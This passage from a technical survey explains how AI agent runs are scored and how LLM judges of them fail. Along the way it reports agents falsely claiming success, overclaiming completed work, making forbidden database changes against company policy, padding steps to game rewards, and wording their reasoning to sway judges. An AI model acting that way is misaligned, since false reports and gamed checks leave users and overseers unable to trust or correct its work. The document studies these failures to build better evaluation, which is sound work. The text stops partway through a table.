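Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. It usually prefers to grade what the agent produced. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks and suggests asking an LLM judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

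A fixed expected outcome can also be too narrow. Anthropic describes a *τ²-Bench* task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned. The run failed because the scoring rules didn't cover that solution.

Rewarding steps also gives an agent an incentive to take unnecessary ones. It can reach a call recall of 1.0 by calling every available tool, and it can collect more +1 labels by dividing its work into smaller steps. Rewarding the share of good steps instead gives the agent an incentive to stop early, before a bad step lowers its share.

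Fan and colleagues generated eight runs for each of a set of research tasks and had language models choose one run per task. With all five scorers, choosing the run with the highest share of good steps worked better than choosing the run with the most good steps. Combining step labels with a judgment of the outcome worked better than relying on the outcome alone. The scorer first kept the runs it judged successful, then used its step labels to choose between them. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the scorer, this raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.2%. The published percentages are all consistent with a set of 53 tasks, which would make the gain four tasks, but accuracy rose with all five scorers.

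Step scores are most useful for explaining failures and comparing runs with the same outcome. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. When a run scores low, a developer can start looking for the cause at the missed milestone or the first step scored −1.

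A bad step should fail the whole run only if it breaks a rule that holds regardless of the result. For example, an airline may require its agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening a booking. An agent that checks afterwards should fail even if the customer is genuine, because it showed the data before knowing who was asking. An unnecessary calendar search does no comparable harm, so a tester can record it as an inefficiency and still pass the run.

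## How an LLM judge of agent runs is built

An LLM judge can score a run on a website that no tester has written checks for. Its accuracy depends on the model behind it, the evidence it receives and the question it has to answer. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods on five models and found no single best method.

### From chat answers to agent runs

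LLM judges became an established way to test chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of answers. GPT-4 then compared the same models' answers.

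On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. When ties are included and those changed verdicts count as ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, compared with 33% for random choices. On non-tied votes, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

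Determining whether a task succeeded is different from predicting a preference. In the chat study, GPT-4 and the human judges saw the same two answers. The fact that shows whether an agent succeeded may be in a database or on a web page that the agent left 20 steps ago, so the tester has to decide what evidence to give the judge.

### What the judge receives

The cheapest judge to run receives only the user's request and the agent's final reply. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested such a judge on a simulated support desk by inserting a single fault into correct runs. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. Similarly, an assistant could delete another team's meeting and still truthfully report that it had booked the small room.

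The judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. This looks like partial success at finding them. But the judge received identical text for each faulty run and the clean run it came from, so it must have been flagging the clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore proposes a different measure:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching clean runs flagged

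The result for this judge is zero. On the same kind of fault, the judge scored 0.69 when it received every step but had to assess only the reply, and 1.00, the maximum, when it was told to check each step.

For agents that operate websites, the evidence is mostly screenshots. A judge that receives only the last one can't check whether the agent set the right price filter three pages earlier. Sending every screenshot avoids this but can overload the model. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) sends a whole run in one request, with up to hundreds of screenshots and about 500 megabytes, and its team got this to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

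Testers also have to decide whether to show the judge the agent's reasoning and final reply. These can help the judge follow a confusing run, but they can contain false claims of success. Some agents don't reveal their reasoning, so a judge that needs it can't score them.

If the tester controls the database, the judge can work from a list of what changed in it. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which trains agents to use computers, does this for tasks in simulated environments. A program lists every database row that differs between the start and the end of the run, and the judge decides whether these changes match the request "and nothing else". For a correct meeting-room run, the list would have one line, the new entry for the small room. If the agent had also deleted a meeting, the list would have a second line. According to *Fara-1.5*, this judge mislabels fewer runs than one that scores screenshots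 against a rubric. But this judge can't assess anything outside the database, such as a false promise in the agent's reply.

### What the judge has to answer

Zheng and colleagues described two basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer at a time. Pairwise comparison can pick up small differences, but n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing ten agents takes 45 judgements per task instead of ten. The order of the two answers can also sway the verdict. Single scores may shift more when the tester changes the judge model.

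Pairwise comparison also doesn't show whether either agent run succeeded, because a judge can correctly prefer one run to another when both have failed. Most judges of agent runs therefore give each run its own verdict.

A reference answer can help with either format. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, showing it the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and then showed it that solution, it accepted a wrong answer in three of 20. Without the reference, it had followed an error in the answer it was grading in at least one case, even though it could solve the problem by itself. For a customer-service agent, the useful reference may be the company's policy, since a judge without it can't tell a correct refusal from an unhelpful one.

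The judge can answer one overall question or several narrower ones. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark for agents that work from images, uses five: whether the agent completed the task, followed instructions, used its tools validly, avoided side effects and gave accurate information. The judge receives the full conversation with all tool calls and results, and a run passes only if all five answers are yes.

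A program separately compares the final data with the expected changes and gives partial credit. The top agent on this score is not the top agent on the judge's assessments. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort came closest to the expected data, scoring 0.865 against 0.848 for Claude Opus 4.5, but it passed 41.5% of the judge's assessments against 48.8%. One misread digit in a phone number lowers the partial credit only slightly, but it can make the whole run fail.

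A rubric written for each task can be more specific than five fixed questions that suit any task. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe what goes wrong when a language model writes such rubrics. They built the Universal Verifier, a judge for web agents, and attribute roughly half of its improvement during development to better rubrics.

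One common fault was a "phantom" criterion, a requirement that the user never stated. A rubric for the meeting-room task might require the assistant to invite the participants. Another fault was overlap between criteria. If one criterion requires the right room and another requires the right room at the right time, an assistant that picks the wrong room loses points twice. The team also found that a model that writes and applies a rubric in the same step tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did, so the Universal Verifier writes its rubric before it receives the run. Some criteria are conditional, so "book the large room if the small one is taken" counts only if the small one is taken.

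The Universal Verifier scores process and outcome separately, because an agent can carry out a task well and still not get the user what they asked for. If an agent finds the right product but then reaches a login page and has no password, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

### WebJudge, step by step

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi et al., 2025) presents WebJudge, a judge for agents on live websites. It receives the task, the list of actions and the screenshots, but not the agent's reasoning or final reply. The task might be, for example, to find the cheapest meeting room for eight people on a rental website, for less than $50 an hour.

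1. **Extract the key points.** A language model lists the requirements stated in the task, without adding any. Here they are room for eight people, a price below $50 and sorting by lowest price. The prompt says that words such as "cheapest" must become a sorting step.
2. **Select the screenshots.** For each screenshot, the model describes the page and rates from 1 to 5 how much it shows about completing the task. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher. The home page would probably drop out, while the page with the price filter would stay.
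3. **Decide.** The model receives the task, the key points, the full list of actions, the selected screenshots and its reasons for selecting them. It writes out its reasoning and then "success" or "failure".

The last prompt contains detailed rules. A filter must match the request exactly, so the run fails if the agent sets a limit of $25 instead of $50, even though the cheapest room might still be at the top of the list. A correct search that finds nothing counts as a success. These rules make verdicts more consistent, but what counts as success is debatable, and people applying a different standard will disagree with some of the verdicts.

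Rating each screenshot takes a separate model call, so a run with 100 screenshots needs about 102 calls. To reduce the load on the large model, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to select the screenshots. This version, WebJudge-7B, needs only two calls to a large model per run.

### How well WebJudge agreed with people

Xue and colleagues assembled Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, to test agents and judges together. They first examined 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths. The new set combines 75 new tasks with others reused or rewritten from older collections. A person needs up to five steps for the 83 easy tasks, six to ten for the 143 medium ones and at least 11 for the 74 hard ones.

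Six agents from 2024 and early 2025 attempted the tasks. At least two people labelled each run, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows how often each judging method, run with either GPT-4o or the reasoning model o4-mini, agreed with the human labels.

| Method | Main evidence | Agreement with GPT-4o (%) | Agreement with o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek | Actions and the agent's reasoning | 66.9 | – |
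| WebVoyager's judge | All screenshots and the final reply | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| Autonomous Evaluation | Last screenshot and actions | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| WebJudge | Selected screenshots and actions | 83.6 | 85.7 |

WebJudge-7B reached 87.0%. Its training data came from three of the six agents, but it also outperformed WebJudge with o4-mini on the other three, averaging 86.0% against 84.1%.

Agreement figures look better than they are when most runs fail. AgentTrek's average covers only three agents, which succeeded on about 30% of tasks. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people about 70% of the time, more often than AgentTrek did.

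A judge can also estimate an agent's success rate well while misjudging many individual runs. For OpenAI's Operator, WebJudge with o4-mini gave a success rate of 58.3%, close to the human figure of 61.3%, but its verdicts differed from the human ones on 49 of the 300 runs. This implies it wrongly accepted about 20 runs and wrongly rejected about 29, so most of the errors cancelled out. Such a judge is good enough to estimate Operator's overall score, but less reliable for choosing individual runs as training examples.

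The older judges did worse on long runs. Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots, and as the number of steps grew, WebVoyager's judge and Autonomous Evaluation both agreed with people markedly less often. Xue and colleagues attribute this to WebVoyager's judge using too many screenshots and Autonomous Evaluation using too few. WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 steps. An average can hide this weakness on long runs. With GPT-4o, WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 76.7% of Operator's runs overall, its best result for any agent.

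The developers of Operator and Browser Use had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, but human labelers counted only 61.3% of Operator's runs and 30.0% of Browser Use's as successful on Online-Mind2Web. Some of the difference comes from WebVoyager's lenient judge, which Browser Use had relied on and which often accepted false claims in the agent's final reply. WebVoyager's tasks were also easier. A simple program that ran one Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The six agents were also instructed not to use Google Search on the Online-Mind2Web tasks.

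WebJudge did less well when Rosset and colleagues tested it on new human labels. With o4-mini, it agreed with people on 72% of the runs in a set of 140 and 64% in a set of 106, even though the second set used Online-Mind2Web tasks. It accepted 22% of the failed runs in the first set and 40% in the second. All the runs came from a small model, Fara-7B, so the mix of errors may have been different. The annotators also used a different standard. They judged whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, so a search that finds nothing could well count as a failure.

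Moving WebJudge to the newer GPT-5.2 did more to make it stricter than to improve it. On the 140 runs, it accepted only 7% of failures but rejected 57% of successes. The Universal Verifier, using the same model, accepted 1% of failures and rejected 32% of successes. It selects screenshots separately for each criterion in its rubric, which its team considers the main reason it outperforms WebJudge. The team had developed it on those 140 runs, so the other 106 are a fairer test. The Universal Verifier agreed with people on 88% of those 106 runs, compared with 74% for WebJudge with GPT-5.2.

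### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge that only receives a record can't look for anything the record leaves out. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a kind of judge that runs its own checks, such as opening a file or querying a database, and bases its verdict on the results.

In an example from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a user asks an agent to turn on "Do Not Disturb" on a computer. The agent reports clicking the switch, but the recorded screenshots don't show whether this worked. The judge takes a new screenshot, notices a notification still on the desktop, investigates further and concludes that the setting is off.

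Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much such access helps a judge. For office and database tasks, they rebuilt the final state by replaying the agents' actions. For search tasks, they gave the judge a web browser. The benchmark has 516 runs and scores judges by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). With tools, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, did about as well from the record alone, scoring 75.1.

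When DeepSeek-V3.2 misjudged a run despite having tools, it had usually made the right checks but misread the results or drawn the wrong conclusion. In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder but left one copy of each behind. The judge found those copies and considered the correct reading of the task, but accepted the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible".

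*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a judge developed at Google and the University of Hong Kong, is meant to limit such errors with fixed rules of evidence. The judge first explores the computer to find its apps, folders and databases. It then writes a rubric and runs checks one at a time, using each result to choose the next. For the meeting-room task, it might find the calendar's database and look for an entry at 15:30.

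The judge reaches a verdict by applying a set of rules to the findings, rather than relying on the model's overall impression. An agent's statement that it has booked a room can prompt a check but can't confirm the booking. The judge can confirm that a requirement was met from one reading of stored data, but it needs two separate checks to conclude that it wasn't. If no mandatory requirement has clearly failed but the evidence leaves at least one unsettled, the judge abstains.

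The table compares VeriCUA with a judge that assesses the recorded run in a single call. Both use Gemini 3 Flash. AndroidWorld consists of smartphone tasks, and ScienceBoard consists of tasks in scientific software.

| Test | Accuracy, single call (%) | Accuracy, VeriCUA (%) | False positive rate, single call (%) | False positive rate, VeriCUA (%) | Runs VeriCUA decided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
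| AndroidWorld | 78.4 | 90.5 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 82 |
| OSWorld | 73.4 | 79.5 | 27.9 | 13.9 | 78 |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6 | 86.4 | 24.8 | 5.4 | 70 |

Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a failure verdict, which by itself helps keep false positives low. But VeriCUA was also more accurate on the runs it decided, at 95.1%, 88.7% and 91.6% on the three tests. Both judges were scored against the benchmarks' own verifiers, so any mistakes in those verifiers would affect both scores.

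Such checks cost more than a single call. To compare the two methods at similar cost on recorded runs, the team had the single-call judge assess each run ten times and limited how far VeriCUA could explore. With ten assessments per run, the single-call judge was right on 83.5% of runs, barely more than the 82.2% with one. VeriCUA was right on 86.4%. Money therefore seems better spent on finding new evidence than on repeating the same judgment.

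*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) reports the cost of a similar judge that looks for harm instead of task success. The judge made about 25 calls per run and cost $0.51 per run with GPT-4.1 or $0.04 with a DeepSeek model. Judging 10,000 runs would cost about $5,100 or $360, respectively.

Their judge inspects the environment without seeing the trajectory. Across 127 harmful runs, it caught 78% of the harms, while a judge that saw only the trajectory caught 60%. Flagging a run when either judge reported harm caught 86% of the harms, because each judge caught some that the other missed. For example, an email to a mailing list may look ordinary in the trajectory, and only the list's membership reveals that an outsider is on it. The environment judge also raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs, while the trajectory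 judge flagged six.

Giving one judge both the trajectory and access to the environment worked less well than combining two separate verdicts. On one set of 150 runs, the judge with both made about 13 calls per run instead of 24, so it seems to have relied on the trajectory instead of checking the environment itself. It also missed more harms than the judge that only inspected the environment.

Because such a judge is expensive and its verdicts vary between runs, Setia and colleagues suggest using it once rather than continuously, on an expanded set of tasks, to find harms that a benchmark's existing checks miss. The developers can then write code that checks for those harms and run it cheaply on every later test.

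## What LLM judges get wrong about agent runs

In 2025, Lù and colleagues measured how often LLM judges misjudge web agents, using their 1,302 expert-labelled trajectories from five benchmarks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use websites that testers host themselves, such as a shop and a forum. AssistantBench uses the live web, and WorkArena and WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a platform for office work. The agents ran on four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL.

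Six experts labelled the runs by whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. They then tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the runs. Most judges received the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's contents).

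The table shows how well five of the judges, and the benchmarks' own rules, identified successful runs.

| Scorer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, page outline | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, page outline | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, page outline | 61.5 | 86.1 |
| NNetNav, summary of page changes | 52.5 | 82.4 |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8 | 55.9 |

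No judge reached 70% precision, and about 30% of the runs that the best judge passed had failed. The published figures imply that it passed about 13% of all failed runs. This false positive rate is much lower than 30% because failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one.

Precision also varied with the tasks. The same GPT-4o judge reached 94.6% on WorkArena's basic tasks but only 63.0% on WorkArena++, which has longer tasks in the same software.

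### Rules err in the other direction

The benchmarks' rules accepted few failed runs but rejected 44% of the successful ones. In one WebArena task, the agent has to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent named the right park in a full sentence, but the rule rejected the answer because it had to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

Overall, the experts counted 27% of the runs as successful, while the GPT-4o judge passed 32% and the rules passed 18%. The size of the error varied between agents, so these scores could also rank the agents in the wrong order. The table gives the success rates of two agents in percent.

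| Agent and tasks | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all tasks | 31.3 | 35.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, all tasks | 22.3 | 31.7 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o, WebArena | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, WebArena | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |

The rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher. Over all tasks, the judge ranked the two models correctly but with a gap of less than four points, and on WebArena it ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, as the rules had. Replacing the rules with this judge would therefore have raised the scores without reliably fixing the ranking.

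### More evidence does not always help

Lù and colleagues found that a GPT-4o mini judge had 64.5% precision and 78.3% recall when given a screenshot of the final page. When they added the page outline, precision fell to 62.1% and recall rose to 81.7%. They conclude that the extra information distracted the judge. But the judge may have just become more lenient, since it also found more of the successes and F1 barely changed (70.8% to 70.6%).

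*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested judges on 931 human-labelled runs of phone agents and held the total number of pixels constant. A GPT-5-mini judge was right on 90.3% of runs with 12 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution, but on only 86.7% with 192 much smaller ones. When the screenshots remained readable, going from the last one alone to 48 spread over the run raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model.

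### Four kinds of mistake

Lù and colleagues also read cases that a GPT-4o judge got wrong, and describe four common types of error.

**The agent misread the screen.** A user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it was the right one. The judge had no screenshot, so it couldn't see the layout, and it accepted the agent's description.

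**The agent gave a false account of its work.** In a WorkArena++ task, the agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, although the page had no filter. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and passed the run.

**The judge missed a detail of the request.** A user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but never bought it. The judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

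**The judge misinterpreted an action.** A user asked for the shortest driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent found it but then used the action for reporting a task as impossible, so the user got no answer. The judge detected the driving time on the screen and passed the run.

These cases don't show how common each type is, but the study of phone agents counted causes for the runs that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong. When the methods ran on Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78 such runs, and in 71 of them the judges had accepted a failure. The main causes were overlooking a condition, such as "nearest" in a request for a car park, and accepting a half-finished task, with 27 cases each. Changing only the model can turn a lenient judge into a strict one. When the same methods ran on GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and in 30 of them the judges had rejected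 a success. The most common cause was relying on the last screenshot when the evidence was in an earlier one.

A judge asked about one requirement at a time should be less likely to miss a detail. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, the judge decides whether each criterion, a short statement about the agent's work, is true. It agreed with the human consensus on 89.9% of 278 such decisions. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people had marked as failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that people had marked as passed.

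These figures are for single criteria, and the errors add up over a whole run. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 8% of satisfied criteria, each independently, and a run must pass all ten of its criteria. A run that satisfies every criterion would then pass only 43% of the time.

### Taking the agent's word for it

In the product and filter cases, the judge accepted the agent's statement even though the page contradicted it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found a clear gap between the work agents did and the work they reported as complete. This may be because their training rewarded them for appearing to finish. An honest agent and an overclaiming one may give the same report on an easy task, but on a tedious task, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

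*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that the wording of an agent's reasoning can sway a judge's verdict even when the agent's actions and observations stay the same.

Telling a judge to check every step solves only part of the problem. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, a 14-billion-parameter judge with this instruction flagged every fault that left the final reply unchanged, and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself. The test included four promises the agent had no basis for making. The judge flagged one of them every time, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases.

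Hiding the agent's closing message from the judge may not help either. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, randomly varied whether judges received this message and found no average effect on how often they accepted failed work. The message may mislead judges more when they have little else to check it against. A judge that gets no screenshots of a web run has to rely heavily on the agent's description, while a judge of a coding agent can read the code.

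### Judges from 2026

Current models accept far fewer failed runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges on 292 of the runs labelled by Lù and colleagues, of which 92 were successful. The false positive rates in the table follow from the published precision and recall. Kev-4B is a small model that returns probabilities without writing out any reasoning.

| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
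|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3 | 54.3 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9 | 34.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1 | 65.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3 | 63.0 | 8.5 |
| Kev-4B | 65.3 | 88.0 | 21.5 |

The large models now undercount successes, as the old rules did. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 19% of the runs successful, although 32% had succeeded. This makes it a fairly safe filter for choosing training examples but a poor guide to an agent's success rate.

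Some of this strictness may come from the test. The judges received text but no screenshots, and Subramanian truncated the final page's outline after 12,000 characters, so the proof of success may sometimes have been missing. The strictness also depends on the threshold for passing a run. Each judge gave a probability of success, and a run passed at 50% or more. Claude Opus 5.5 gives a randomly chosen successful run a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one about 93% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore accept some of the successful runs that were rejected, but also more of the failed ones.

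LLM judges still find side effects hard to detect. In the 2025 tests, the GPT-4o judge flagged 92% of the runs that had side effects, but about 12 of every 13 runs it flagged had none, for an F1 of 14%. The large models in the newer test scored between 27% and 34%, though these figures are rough because only 19 runs had side effects. The same judges recognised repetition much more easily, scoring between 84% and 90%.

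### Consistent but wrong

Testers sometimes run a judge twice on the same material and treat matching verdicts as a sign of quality. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, shows that such matches can be weak evidence of it. Two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, produced 2,160 conversations on 90 airline and shop tasks from *τ²-Bench*. The benchmark's native score checks the final database and the required actions against a reference. Im compared this score with the verdicts of a GPT-4.1 mini judge, which received each conversation and the agent's tool calls but neither the reference nor the company's policy.

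The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the conversations, but it agreed with the native score on only 56.2%. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed on the native score, and failed 17 of the 1,153 that passed.

By these counts, the judge passed about 96% of all conversations, which explains much of its consistency. Two unrelated judges that each passed 96% at random would agree about 92% of the time. A judge that passed everything would be perfectly consistent and agree with the native score on 53% of the conversations, almost as many as this one did.

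The disagreement alone doesn't show that the judge was wrong, since fixed checks often reject good work. So Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any scorer's verdict. The table gives estimates for all 2,160 conversations, based on whether the agent handled the request correctly. The last row is calculated from the share of conversations that the annotators passed.

| Scorer | Agreed with annotators (%) | Wrongly passed (% of all) | Wrongly failed (% of all) |
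|---|---|---|---|
| Native score | 81.8 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0.0 |
| Judge | 58.4 | 39.9 | 1.8 |
| Passing everything | 56.8 | 43.2 | 0.0 |

In 43% of all conversations, the judge passed work that the native score failed. The judge was wrong in roughly three quarters of these disagreements. In the rest, about 11% of all conversations, it correctly passed good work that the reference didn't allow for.

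The human labels aren't fully reliable either. The two annotators agreed in 84% of cases on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, before discussing their differences. They agreed in only 65% on whether it had followed company policy, and in 74% after clarifying the criterion. No scorer did better on policy than marking every conversation as compliant, so the study can't show which one detects violations best.

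### Eleven forbidden changes

In one conversation, a customer asks an airline's agent for a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The run fails on the benchmark's native score because the final database is wrong, but the LLM judge passes it.

Among the 120 conversations, the annotators confirmed 11 cases like this, in which the agent changed data it should have left alone. Im tried three models as judges, giving them the full conversations with and without the airline's or shop's policy. For comparison, Im also used a simple rule that involves no language model. It fails a run if the agent made no change to the data when the task called for one, or made a change when the task didn't.

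| Scorer | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Native score | 0 | 9 |

The older models still passed nearly all the forbidden changes when they had the policy and every tool result, so missing information doesn't explain their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol did use the policy, but it also rejected most of the correct runs. Some of those rejections may reflect a different standard. The annotators had agreed to count a run as compliant if its final state followed the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes, but a judge reading the policy literally could object to those mistakes.

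The rule's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because a run counted among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, which is what the rule detects. A fairer test is the full set of 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The rule caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the native score caught 40. In 25 of the 29 runs that the rule missed, the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

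Even so, the rule agreed with the annotators on the handling of the request about as often as the best judge did (77% against 74%, a difference that could be chance). It costs almost nothing to run, so a tester can use it alongside a judge. But a person first has to do the difficult part of the judging, which is deciding whether each task calls for a change. For a cancellation, that depends on the ticket and the policy.

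### Errors that depend on the agent

An LLM judge can make different errors on different agents even when its model and prompt stay the same. Li had three judges assess code changes for 250 reported faults, taken from 35 public entries to SWE-bench Verified, and used the software's tests to determine which changes worked. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed changes from more capable agents, even on the same tasks. The same pattern appeared across eight versions of another coding agent, probably because a stronger agent's failures look more like correct solutions. If so, a developer who compares a new agent with its weaker predecessor will tend to overestimate the improvement.

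A judge can also reverse a comparison by applying a different standard. The database check in *τ-bench* scored one customer-service agent nine points above another, but one of Li's four judges ranked them the other way round because it marked down the higher-scoring agent for a procedural habit that the check ignores. The lower mark was justified if the habit broke company policy, but not if it was only a matter of style.

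## Judges' preference for their own outputs

LLM judges can show self-preference, a tendency to score their own outputs higher than the quality warrants. This matters most when a tester compares several models and uses one of them, or a closely related model, as the judge.

A judge's preference for its own outputs is hard to measure because those outputs may be the best ones. Suppose model A judges two meeting-room assistants and passes 80% of the runs by its own assistant but only 60% of those by model B's. If these are the true success rates, A has shown no bias. If both assistants succeeded 70% of the time, A's judging has given its own assistant a 20-point advantage. The pass rates are the same in both cases, so the tester needs another measure of quality to tell them apart.

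In 2023, Zheng and colleagues listed "self-enhancement bias" among the possible weaknesses of LLM judges. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models can recognise their own text, and that the better a model is at this, the more it favours that text. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues object that such studies count how often a judge chooses its own answer, which mixes the judge's preference for its own text with the quality of the answer.

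### Separating preference from quality

If people have labelled the runs, a tester can compare how much the judge overrates its own model with how much it overrates another:

self-preference = (J_own − H_own) − (J_other − H_other)

In the web-agent results of Lù and colleagues, a GPT-4o judge gave both agents higher success rates than people did. The gap was 4.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.4 for Qwen2.5-VL, so the judge was 5.4 points more lenient towards the other model than towards its own. The study wasn't designed to test self-preference, and one agent's failures may have been easier to spot than the other's.

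Chen and colleagues replace the human labels with "gold" judges, a panel of three models that wrote neither answer. Judge A chooses between its own answer and model B's on many questions, and the gold judges do the same. The DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

DBG = w_A − w*

where w_A is the share of comparisons that A awards to itself and w* is the share that the gold judges award to A. In the model behind this formula,

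w_A = average of σ(δ + b)

w* = average of σ(δ)

where δ is the amount by which A's answer is better, b is A's bias towards its own answer, and σ is a curve that turns a difference in score into a chance of winning. If the answers are equally good (δ = 0) and b is 0.5, A awards itself 62% of comparisons instead of 50%, for a DBG score of 12 points. If A's answers are much better (δ = 3), the same bias raises its share only from 95% to 97%. DBG scores are therefore hard to compare between models that faced opponents of different strength.

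Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, while the gold judges awarded it 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Without the gold judges, Qwen would seem to show mild self-preference, because Llama awarded it only 50.0%.

The gold judges may also be biased, which would make the DBG score too low if they favour A's answers and too high if they are biased against them. Chen and colleagues assume that these biases are small or cancel out. As a check, they had people compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The gold judges gave the larger model 66% of the wins and people gave it 63%, although the judges and people agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. A three-point error would be as large as the DBG scores of several bigger models in the study, so those scores don't clearly differ from zero.

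Poor judgement can also look like self-preference. If the gold judges pick a weak model's output in 10% of comparisons and the model picks at random, it chooses its own output 50% of the time and gets a DBG score of 40 points without any self-preference. This may explain much of the 41.7 points that Chen and colleagues report for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, matched against a 70-billion-parameter opponent. They also found that larger models were less biased, which may partly reflect that larger models are better judges.

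### Eight judges and the same answers

A more recent study holds the answer fixed and changes only the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the team calculated

D = average place from the other seven judges − place from the model that wrote it

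A positive D means the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the others did. The table's middle two columns are calculated from the published values of D and the share of competitors that each judge ranked below its own answer.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other judges | D |
|---|---|---|---|
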